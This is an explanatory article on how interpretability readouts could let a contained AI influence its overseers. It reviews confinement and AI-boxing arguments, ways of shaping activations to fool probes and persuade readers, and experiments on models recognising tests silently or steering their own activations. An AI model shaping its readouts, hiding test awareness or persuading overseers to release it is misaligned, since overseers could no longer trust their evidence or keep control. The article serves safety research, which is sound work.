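# Interpretability readouts as a channel through which a contained AI could influence its overseers

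## What are interpretability readouts, and what is a contained AI?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Its tools measure what is inside the network and present the results in a form people can examine, such as a score, a diagram, a label or a passage of text. A readout is anything such a tool displays about a model's internals. A contained AI is a system that its operators run so that it can affect the outside world only through channels they chose to open. A developer may isolate a model in this way and study its internals to decide how far to trust it. Because readouts depend on the model's own computation and people act on them, they are also a route from the isolated model to the outside world. This raises the question of whether a model could use them to influence its overseers.

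### Isolation and insight

Containment comes in degrees. Under strict containment, a model runs on machines with no network connection and communicates only through a text terminal whose traffic the operators log. A looser setup lets the model run code in a sandbox (a walled-off part of a computer) and call a short list of approved tools. In both cases, containment means that the operators choose the model's channels to the outside, so a channel nobody meant to open is a failure of containment.

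Isolation limits what a model can do, but it doesn't show the operators what kind of model they have. Someone must eventually decide whether to release it, connect it to more tools or keep it where it is, and that decision requires evidence. Design documents won't provide it because these systems are grown more than they are built, as Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, crediting the phrase to his colleague Chris Olah. Amodei also doubts that talking to a model can settle whether it deceives, and compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists. In the long run, he hopes developers will run a "brain scan" on a model as part of testing and deploying it.

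Behavioural tests also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when a Claude model was tested for destructive actions while writing code, text readouts showed signs that it recognised the test 16% of the time, though it never mentioned this in its own words. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations on the company's website. This evidence also comes from a readout, so it is only as reliable as the tool that produced it.

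Suppose a laboratory has trained a new model and keeps it in isolation. An overseer (a person, or a system acting for people, who judges the model and decides what happens to it) must decide whether to release it. In one test, the staff asked the model to repair a faulty program and report whether the repair worked. It failed on one case, and the model said so. The overseer wants to know whether the model is honest in general or was honest only because it recognised a test. The interpretability team provides three readouts from that run, all of which look reassuring: a score of 0.08 from a deception probe, an attribution graph for the word "failed" in the model's report, and a paragraph in plain English about the model's internal state at that word.

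### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

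The lists in between are the activations. A single activation, written h, may hold thousands of numbers. The model produces one for every token at every layer, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens passing through 60 layers produces 600,000 activations. Looking at the raw numbers helps very little, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

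### Probes

The sparest readout comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from activations. They collect activations from texts they have already labelled, say honest and deceptive answers. They leave the language model itself untouched and fit a list of weights w and a single number b, so that

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out near 1 for deceptive text and near 0 for honest text. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

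In an invented example, a probe has weights w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.9) and bias b = −1.5, and the activation is h = (0.8, −0.5, 2.0). Then w·h = 0.8 − 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.4, adding b gives 0.9, and the score is σ(0.9), or about 0.71. A different activation, (0.4, 0.5, 2.0), gets the same score, because w·h = 0.4 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.4. The score depends only on the activation's component along the direction of the weights.

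Probes are popular because they need little compute or labelled data. A linear probe on one layer takes almost no compute to run and needs only tens to hundreds of labelled examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). Google has deployed probes on its Gemini models to look for misuse by users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks.

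A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which of the model's layers it reads. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained deception probes at successive layers and found that accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and fell slightly towards the end. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used the single layer that best separated honest from deceptive examples, while *Telling FIBS* (2026) used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

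The builder must also combine the token scores into a single score. The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages over the whole text, which can dilute a short harmful passage in a long prompt. One of their designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so the same activations can produce a quite different result. If the laboratory's 0.08 is an average over the model's whole report, the probe could still have scored a few words much higher.

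### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which of a model's internal features contributed to a particular output, and how strongly. A feature is a pattern of activity that often matches a concept a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a capital city".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a more legible substitute network to imitate the MLP parts of the original, using features of which only about a hundred are active at any one token. Their largest substitute for an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a set that left out the easy predictions. For any single prompt, they correct the substitute's errors by adding "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns unchanged. The outputs on that prompt then match exactly,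 but the substitute may still compute them differently.

The graph describes the patched substitute. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each edge represents one node's contribution to another. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has activity 3 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input.

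Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than the graph because it acts on the model itself.

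Even a short prompt produces a raw graph with millions of edges, which is far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph with an algorithm that typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then name the features, usually by looking at texts that activate them, and merge related ones by hand into a few boxes. The overseer sees the resulting diagram, with, for example, an arrow from "test case fails" to "say failed". Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the published diagrams are subjective simplifications, and that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

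### Descriptions in words, and a model's own words

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed in *LATENTQA* that activations be questioned in ordinary language, because scores and circuits take training to interpret. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. In an early example, Pan and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to play the mathematician Claude Shannon. They then gave their verbaliser only the activations from the user's next message, which did not mention him. When asked about the model's most famous discovery, the verbaliser answered with information theory.

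The paragraph in the release example comes from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, a newer design in which a second model must rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's words. It is the richest of the three readouts because it can contain information nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe measures only the one property its builders chose.

It also reads like testimony, so it can be confused with a model's own explanation of its reasons. The model writes that explanation, and nothing forces it to match the computation. A tool computes a readout from the model's internal state, whether or not the model has written anything on the subject. The two differed in Anthropic's blackmail test, set in a simulated office where Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never raised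 the possibility of a test. The NLA's text for the same run included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The "me" is the verbaliser's wording, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they cannot directly check whether it reports something the audited model represented.

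They could do somewhat better in a case about arithmetic. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph also showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the question, and that the model gave its earlier answer more weight than the tool's result. Two quite different methods thus supported an account that the model had not given.

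### From activation to decision

Between the model's internal state and the overseer's decision lie a tool, a display and a reader, and something drops out at each step.

The team makes the first selection before running any tool, when it chooses which activations to examine. Limited compute often restricts that choice. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, all at one layer. The laboratory's paragraph covers one activation out of perhaps 600,000.

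The tool then compresses its input. The probe reduces an activation to one number, and the substitute network puts whatever it fails to reproduce into error nodes. The verbaliser's description covers only part of its input and sometimes includes made-up details.

Designers simplify again when they build the display. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard from a Harvard laboratory that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. It has a few categories, such as age, gender and income, each with a slider. Participants at a related workshop objected that such interfaces often simplify a complex system in ways that obscure it. At the imaginary laboratory, the display might show the overseer a green light instead of 0.08.

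Readers also select which parts of a readout to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA text for its themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. A reader who follows that advice can form different beliefs from one who relies on a single vivid sentence in the same text.

The last part is the rule that turns a belief or a score into an action. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that an operator deploys a score, a way of combining scores and a threshold. A probe that produces good scores can still fail when used with the other two. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. Over a harmless task of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Operators who cannot tolerate that many false alarms must set a stricter threshold, which makes the probe miss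 more harmful steps.

In one of Gao's experiments, a probe monitored an AI agent that had just read a planted malicious instruction. The probe ranked dangerous attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time, but at the threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction. Gao considers 38 cases too few to draw a firm conclusion about the probe. The laboratory also uses an alarm threshold for its model. A score of 0.08 lets the release go ahead if the threshold is 0.5, but sends the run to a human reviewer if it is 0.05.

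## Why might reading a model's internals give it a way to influence people?

The worry that a readout could let a contained model influence people comes from computer security work that predates interpretability research. Researchers wanted to stop an untrusted program from passing on information through outputs they could not simply forbid.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the customer blocks the program from reading any other files, it may still leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that leaks are harder to notice than ordinary faults, because a faulty program gives the customer wrong results, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

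Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson thought this impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He sorted leaks into three types. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can write something for an outsider to read later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Covert channels are not meant to carry information, and his example was the program's effect on how busy the machine is.

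Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" gives the bill for using a program as an example of a legitimate channel. The program's owner must get a copy, so the program could encode private data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

A readout resembles the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. The operators open the channel on purpose, its form is restricted, and the untrusted party has some effect on what it contains. Lampson's full remedy for such channels was masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into them. Masking can work for a bill, because the owner can publish prices and the customer can compute the charge, but an overseer who fixed a readout's contents in advance would learn nothing from it. That leaves the partial remedy he suggested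 for covert channels when the customer can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the channel can carry.

Lampson's program has a partner outside, and the two can agree on a code. If they have arranged that a bill ending in 7 means a merger is going ahead, one digit is enough to pass on the news. An overseer has no such arrangement with the model, so anything that passes through a readout has to influence someone who is trying to judge the model, or the result of a rule that such a person wrote. A readout is therefore harder to exploit than the amount of information in it suggests.

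### Observing an isolated AI

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to artificial intelligence. Yampolskiy set out to formalise a question that the philosopher David Chalmers had raised in 2010 about the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Chalmers imagined that people would first run advanced AI systems in a virtual world, from which ideally nothing could leak, and study them there before deciding whether to give them access to the real world.

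Chalmers argued that a virtual world that leaks no information is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on anyone is useless, and information leaves the virtual world as soon as people observe it. Those observers also control whether the AI gets out. An AI that understood human psychology well enough could behave in ways that led them to release it, without ever talking to them.

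Most of Chalmers's argument about people who watch an AI's behaviour also applies to readouts, because interpretability gives them a closer view of the same system. He concluded that operators must also stop information from leaking in, including information about themselves and any hints that the virtual world has designers. Today's language models are not isolated in this way, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers still saw a use for containment, and thought it was more likely to work in the early stages, before AI systems far exceed human ability.

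Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for confining AI systems more securely, which he hoped might delay the harm from them while people benefited from them. *The AI containment problem*, a summary of the argument published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, describes secure long-term confinement as unlikely but expresses hope of giving researchers a little more time. It also gives an example of a covert channel, in which an AI sends Morse code by controlling a cooling fan.

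In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found considerable difficulties even with an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. One response is to limit the AI to answering a few multiple-choice questions, which Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy discuss in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They consider this an effective way to stop the AI from persuading people to release it, but expect it to make the system much less useful and much harder to study.

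One of the same paper's requirements for containing a highly capable AI is closely related to interpretability. Babcock and colleagues write that a programmer who inspects the AI's state with a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, should see the computation the AI actually performed. The AI should have no control over what the debugger displays. They add that beyond some level of intelligence people should stop talking to an untrusted AI, and that at a still higher level even log files and metrics need great care.

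Operators can meet the debugger requirement by keeping the AI away from the tool and its files. This protection would not stop shaping, in which a model alters its internal states because of the effect on a readout. Shaping happens before the tool takes its reading, so the model does not need to touch the tool or its files. The tool accurately records a computation that the model carried out partly to influence the record.

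In slides for a talk on containment, Babcock offered the rule of thumb that information is safer to look at when an AI controls it less directly. By that standard, a readout should be safer than the model's own words, because training optimised the process that produces those words, while the model may have much weaker control over its activations. The next section takes up the empirical question of how much weaker that control is.

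### Two arguments from 2022

*Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel*, a 2022 forum post, describes a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that is still in training and has goals its developers don't share. The post's author expects the AI's internal activity to take over the tool that reads it. This would be simpler than hiding its plans from interpretability tools, which other writers had worried about.

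The author thinks interpretability tools will be too complex for anyone to prove them free of flaws. The AI supplies the tools' input, and the author argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find any flaws they have. As a precedent, the author cites DNA made to carry malicious software that infects the computer sequencing it. The author concludes that developers must give an AI the right goals before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could corrupt any tool they used on it.

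One reader replied that engineers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws, and that such an interface is far easier to secure than the AI or its training environment because it is far simpler. The reader added that some setups don't need a person to read the output, so there is nobody to trick. For example, a system could cut the power automatically whenever the tool detected a particular plan. The author agreed that an automatic shut-off would be quite secure, but thought it wouldn't help because a superintelligence would make sure the tool never detected the plan.

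Another reader said that this assumes a superintelligence, whereas people will first face more capable successors of current systems. The author agreed and said the claim was only that beyond some level of ability nothing can fix the problem, and that developers might pass that level without noticing. Another reply was that much less capable systems are already dangerous. An AI of roughly human ability could cause a catastrophe, even though humans are nowhere near intelligent enough to do what the post describes.

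The author then retreated to a weaker claim that matters more for a contained model. If encryption sealed off the entire training process and the operators read the interpretability results on a separate computer with no other use, the AI could influence people only through those results. The author thought this would be easy, because operators will presumably continue training or release the AI when they see results they regard as good, so the AI will make sure they see such results.

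There is little evidence for the takeover claim. *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* asserts that flaws must exist but gives no example in an interpretability tool. The claim is also much more plausible for some tools than for others. A linear probe does so little arithmetic that engineers can check it thoroughly, but they would find it much harder to check an AI agent that reads text and runs other programs. The weaker claim would apply even to a perfectly secure tool. However, it requires the model to have precise control over its own activations, which the author takes for granted.

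One of the people who replied was on a team that had just published its own post, written during a training programme for safety researchers. The team argues that researchers learn something from every channel between them and a contained AI, but that each channel also gives the AI a chance to manipulate them. Security specialists call such manipulation social engineering, and the team considers it the most likely way for containment to fail. It therefore argues that researchers should open a channel only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. To compare channels, the team proposes estimating the benefit and harm per bit of information, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

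This leads to a particular order of tests:

1. Automated tests that return very little, such as a percentage.
2. Experiments that return more information and look for very specific signs of unwanted behaviour.
3. Coarse interpretability tools, for a rough check of the model's goals.
4. Finer interpretability tools, to look for deception.

The researchers retrain or set aside any model that fails a step. If a model passes every step, they can release it or keep repeating the tests. The team strongly recommends repeating them because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, but it expects that managers or competitors might force a release. The most detailed readouts come last, so people see them only for models that have passed everything else. In the release example, the overseer would see the probe's score before anyone read the plain-English paragraph.

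By the same reasoning, the team concludes that researchers working with a sufficiently capable model should remove an interpretability tool or a researcher from the project unless the information gained is worth the risk. Each additional reader is another person the AI might persuade. The team's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA chatbot, came to see it as a "sweet kid", shared confidential information about it and eventually lost his job. The team acknowledges that this happened by accident and that LaMDA very probably didn't plan it. Lemoine was also conversing with the chatbot, so his case is weak evidence about how anyone would react to a score or a diagram.

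The team had its own doubts about counting bits. The same amount of information can be more dangerous when people have to go through it quickly, because they judge better when they have time to think. A model might also be able to disguise its intentions in one channel but not in another. A count of bits treats the two channels alike, although the second is far more valuable to the researchers.

One reader argued that if a dangerous and capable AI is already running in a box, humanity is probably lost, so researchers should work on AI that doesn't need a box. Another answered that the internet and modern operating systems are full of security holes, yet people still benefit from their imperfect safeguards. A third thought isolation essential because it lets developers test a system, find its faults and try again. Much of this disagreement is about how capable the contained AI is. The choice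 of readouts hardly matters if the AI could defeat any container, but they may be its best route to influencing people if the container can hold it.

### Conditions for influence

These arguments assume a good deal about the model and about the people who study it. For a model to influence its overseers through a readout, four things must be true:

- The readout depends on internal states that the model can alter.
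- The model can predict how a change in those states will affect the readout and the people who use it.
- The model has a reason to try.
- People act on the result, either directly or through a rule they have set up.

A model may have no useful control over the activations it would need to change to influence its overseers. It might be able to think about bridges when asked, yet be unable to lower a deception probe's score while deceiving someone. The deception may require the activity that the probe detects, in which case the model could lower the score only by not deceiving.

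To predict how a readout will influence people, the model would have to know that someone may be looking, have some idea of what the tool measures, and know which display leads to the outcome it prefers. Operators can withhold some of this knowledge. Babcock and colleagues recommend that an AI should be unable to inspect its tripwires (automatic checks that shut the system down) in detail, even if it can examine the rest of itself. It is much harder to withhold general knowledge of people from a model that learned from their writing.

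Training can produce a similar result without the model predicting anything. If developers keep retraining models until the readouts look good, some of the resulting models may still have the original fault. This isn't shaping in the sense used here, but it makes the readout less reliable as evidence in much the same way.

A model could have an ordinary motive to influence the people reading its internals. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. Passing only has to serve one of its goals, which need not include escape. Some proposals try to remove the motive. In one design for a question-answering AI, the operators are certain to shut the system down before anyone reads its answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating the readers. This seems hard to copy for a readout meant to decide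 what happens to the same model.

Operators control the last condition more fully than the others. A readout that affects no decision gives a model no influence, however well the model can shape it. If an automatic rule acts on the readout, no person has to read it, but people chose the rule, and the model's future still depends on what the readout shows.

These conditions tend to occur together, so it would be a mistake to estimate the chance of each separately and multiply the results. A more capable model is likely to be better both at controlling its internal states and at predicting what people will do. Overseers may also rely on readouts most when a model is too capable for them to judge by its behaviour.

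### Reassurance, persuasion and attacks on software

A shaped readout could affect the outside world in three ways, and each calls for a different defence. The simplest is false reassurance, where an unsafe model produces the readout a safe model would have produced, such as a low score from a deception probe. Even a careful, sceptical overseer will then make the wrong decision, because the evidence is misleading.

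Persuasion works through the content of the readout. A paragraph from an activation verbaliser might suggest that the model suffers in isolation, or that a rival laboratory is about to release something dangerous and only this model can prevent it. A reader could then want to help the model even though nothing in the text shows that the model is safe. For this to work, the readout must be able to hold a message, and the model must be able to get its chosen message through the tool, which is much harder than lowering a score.

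An attack on software would target the program that computes or displays the readout, bypassing the reader's judgement. In their guidelines for sandboxing software, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) mention cyberattacks from inside the container as a separate danger from social engineering and information leaks. They had earlier suggested in *The AGI Containment Problem* that an AI might exploit a flaw in its own software "by thinking certain thoughts". Neither that paper nor the 2022 post demonstrates such an attack on an interpretability tool, so it remains hypothetical.

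Lampson still offers a sensible precaution against it. He held that when a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too. For interpretability, this means running the tool in its own container, with only the access it needs to produce its display.

The defences against false reassurance and persuasion conflict. If the laboratory replaces the verbaliser's paragraph with a green light, the model loses almost any chance to persuade the overseer. But a green light is enough to give false reassurance, and it leaves the overseer nothing to check. A fuller display makes false reassurance harder for an unsafe model, because the score, the graph and the paragraph would all have to look innocent and agree with one another, but it also gives the model more opportunity to persuade.

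### How much a readout can carry

Capacity, the most information a readout could carry, puts a number on that room. If a tool can produce N different displays, one display carries at most log₂ N bits. The following figures use round numbers for four kinds of readout:

| Readout | Number of possible displays | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no alarm | 2 | 1 bit |
| Percentage in whole numbers, 0 to 100 | 101 | about 6.7 bits |
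| 100 features chosen from a million | about 10^442 | about 1,470 bits |
| 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^2500 | about 8,300 bits |

The figure for features is for a simplified attribution graph that shows which features were active but not the connections between them. Choosing one feature from a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, so choosing 100 in a fixed order would take about 1,993 bits. Since the order doesn't matter, we subtract log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, which leaves about 1,470 bits. The connections in a real graph would add considerably more.

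A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so a 500-token passage carries at most about 8,300 bits. Real text carries much less because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. If the writer chose each token from eight equally likely options, each would carry 3 bits and the passage would carry 1,500, roughly as much as the set of 100 features can. The passage is still more likely to persuade people, because they can read it.

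How a team samples and summarises its results can affect a readout's capacity as much as the tool it uses. A probe that shows a percentage for each token of a 10,000-token transcript has a capacity of about 67,000 bits. If the team averages those scores into one percentage, the capacity falls to 6.7 bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 activations from each transcript. A verbaliser that wrote 500 tokens about each of those activations could carry up to 415,000 bits per transcript.

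These figures are all upper limits. They count the differences between possible displays but don't show whether a model could choose among them, or whether a reader would care, since even 8,300 bits give a reader no reason to act if they are nonsense.

At the other extreme, a single bit can decide a release. Babcock's slides credit Yampolskiy with the strictest policy, a few multiple-choice questions, and explain that so few bits leave no room to hide messages or tricks. That is right about messages, since an argument can't fit into one bit, but the bit's effect depends on the rule attached to it. If the laboratory releases every model that gets a green light, that bit determines whether a model is released or stays isolated. Lampson's program and its owner had to agree on a code beforehand. Here the laboratory's release rule serves as the code, so a model that can guess the rule needs no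 partner outside.

The overseer's question is small as well. Suppose that before seeing any readout, the overseer puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%. The uncertainty in that yes-or-no question is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits.

A readout can supply at most 0.72 bits towards the answer on average, even if its capacity is 8,300 bits. The rest of a long paragraph may be very useful, since it can suggest why a model behaves as it does and what to test next, but any persuasion would also have to be there. This somewhat supports the order of tests in the second 2022 post, which puts small automated tests before detailed readouts.

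### What a clean readout is worth

Even if no reader is ever deceived by a message, shaping can do damage by making reassuring results weaker evidence of safety. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how much weaker. In an invented example, 20% of the models that reach the overseer are unsafe, 95% of safe models produce a clean readout (one that raises no concern), and 10% of unsafe models also do because the tool sometimes misses the problem.

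Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 760 of those look clean. Another 200 are unsafe and 20 of those look clean. A clean result therefore comes from one of 780 models, of which 20 are unsafe:

P(unsafe | clean) = (0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

The readout has lowered the risk from 20% to about 2.6%, which might well justify a release. Now suppose that unsafe models can always match the 95% rate of safe ones. Then 190 of the 200 unsafe models look clean, out of 950 clean results in total, and

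P(unsafe | clean) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 20%.

The probe's result leaves the overseer with the same estimate the calculation started from. It provides no evidence about safety, even if the probe works as its designers intended on every activation it receives.

A clean result becomes less reliable well before every unsafe model can look clean as often as a safe one. If half of unsafe models can do this and the other half look clean 10% of the time, a model with a clean result has about a 12% chance of being unsafe. If only one in ten can do it, the chance is about 4.6%. Once about 12% of unsafe models can do it, a laboratory that refuses to release any model with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe would break its own rule by relying on a clean result.

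An overseer who knows that shaping is possible can allow for it. In the worst case, they ignore the readout, keep the estimate at 20% and look for other evidence. The greater danger is an overseer who still relies on the old error rate, believes the risk is 2.6% when it is really 20%, and releases a model that they would have kept in isolation without the tool.

If unsafe models can shape their readouts, a bad readout remains more informative than a clean one. With the original numbers, 40 safe models and 180 unsafe ones fail to look clean, so a model with a bad readout has an 82% chance of being unsafe. If half of the unsafe models can look clean as often as safe ones do, that chance falls only to about 70%, while the risk that a model with a clean readout is unsafe rises more than fourfold. An unsafe model that wants to be released has no reason to produce a bad readout, so an overseer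 who suspects shaping can still take one seriously while giving much less weight to a clean readout. A bad readout becomes uninformative only if all unsafe models can look clean as often as safe ones do.

The most important number in this calculation, how often unsafe models look safe, is also the hardest to measure. A laboratory can estimate it by testing its tool on models it has trained to deceive or to hide something. But a model that successfully shapes its readouts would look safe to the laboratory, so it would never enter that test set. The measured 10% could therefore be correct for the models in the set and far too low for the one awaiting release.

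## Can a model change its own activations on purpose?

How often an unsafe model could look safe depends first on whether models can change the internal states that interpretability tools read. Models always do this in a trivial sense, because every new token produces new activations. To shape its activations, a model must move them towards a target, preferably without changing its text, which the overseers also read. Researchers have tested this since 2025, mostly with harmless targets such as the concept of bread. The results range from strong control to almost none, depending largely on how much the experimenters tell the model about the target.

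### Detecting, reporting and altering

A person whose heart is racing may notice it, tell a doctor about it or slow it down. They can do some of these things without the others. For example, they can notice it and tell no one, or slow it by sitting down to read without ever noticing that it was racing.

The same distinctions apply to a language model. It detects an internal state if some later part of its computation registers that state. It reports the state if its output also describes it, and the description is more than a lucky guess. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. A model that calls itself a neural network because it learned that sentence in training doesn't meet this standard. Altering a state doesn't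 require being able to describe it.

The best-known test of detection is in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The result was a concept vector, a list of numbers representing the concept. In a different conversation, he explained to the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.

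At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models almost never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. In the successful trials, the model detected the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey checked that the injections didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. He cautions that other details in its answers, such as how the injected thought felt, may be invented.

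Models can also report some states that arise without injection. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured how easily each competing answer could be decoded from the activations, then asked the models to predict that measurement from examples. The models' predictions were often well above chance.

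To shape a readout, a model would have to alter its activations, but it wouldn't have to report anything about them. Detecting its own internal states would help it check whether its efforts were working, but may not be necessary. Lindsey thinks that control over internal states probably uses very different mechanisms from detection, and may not require introspective awareness at all. The 20% detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could alter what a tool reads.

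### Neurofeedback with people and with models

Several experiments on activation control borrow from neurofeedback, in which researchers measure a person's brain activity and show it to them as a simple signal, which the person then tries to change. In studies of fear, for example, people look at frightening pictures while a computer turns their brain activity into a fear score. They can use any mental strategy to lower the score, such as imagining that a pictured spider is lovely.

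In a variant called decoded neurofeedback, participants don't know what they are supposed to change. They look at a picture, perhaps of a face, and try to make a circle on the screen as large as possible. A classifier that the researchers trained beforehand sets the circle's size from their brain activity. If the classifier detects how much someone likes a face, the circle grows when the activity looks more like liking. Participants learn by trial and error over many rounds, and the researchers then test whether the participants find the face more attractive than before.

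The classifier does the same job as a probe, so the technique is easy to adapt. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour.

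For each sentence, the researchers averaged the model's activations at one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labeled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. They then showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels, which the prompt described as scores of "the activation of your brain", without telling it which direction the labels came from.

The researchers then gave the model one of three tasks. In the reporting task, it had to predict the label of a new sentence. In "explicit control", it had to write a new sentence that would get a given label. In "implicit control", it received the same instruction, but the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could succeed only by processing that sentence differently.

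They measured control with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d = (mean score when imitating label 1 − mean score when imitating label 0) / pooled standard deviation.

If the two averages were 3 and 1 and the standard deviation was 2, d would be 1. For scores that follow a bell curve, a d of 1 means a random score from the group with the higher average is higher than a random score from the other group about 76% of the time. At a d of 0.5 this falls to about 64%, and at 0 it is 50%.

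Both kinds of control worked to some extent, but implicit control was much weaker and was close to zero in the early layers. Control was generally stronger with more examples, in deeper layers and in larger models, and it was stronger in Llama 3 than in Qwen 2.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes pushed its scores beyond their normal range when it could write its own sentence.

Some directions were much easier to control than others. The easiest was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences, the direction a morality probe would use. The researchers also tried principal components, directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Most of these have no obvious meaning. The models controlled the high-ranking components better than the low-ranking ones, and reporting followed the same pattern.

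When a model tried to change one direction in its activations, it also changed others that it hadn't been asked to change. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target by the average effect across all the directions they measured. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th, so trying to move one of those low-ranking directions moved others more, on average. They estimate from this that the models could control between 32 and 128 dimensions of their activations, out of thousands. A model that tried to change one readout would therefore probably disturb others.

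### Control or imitation?

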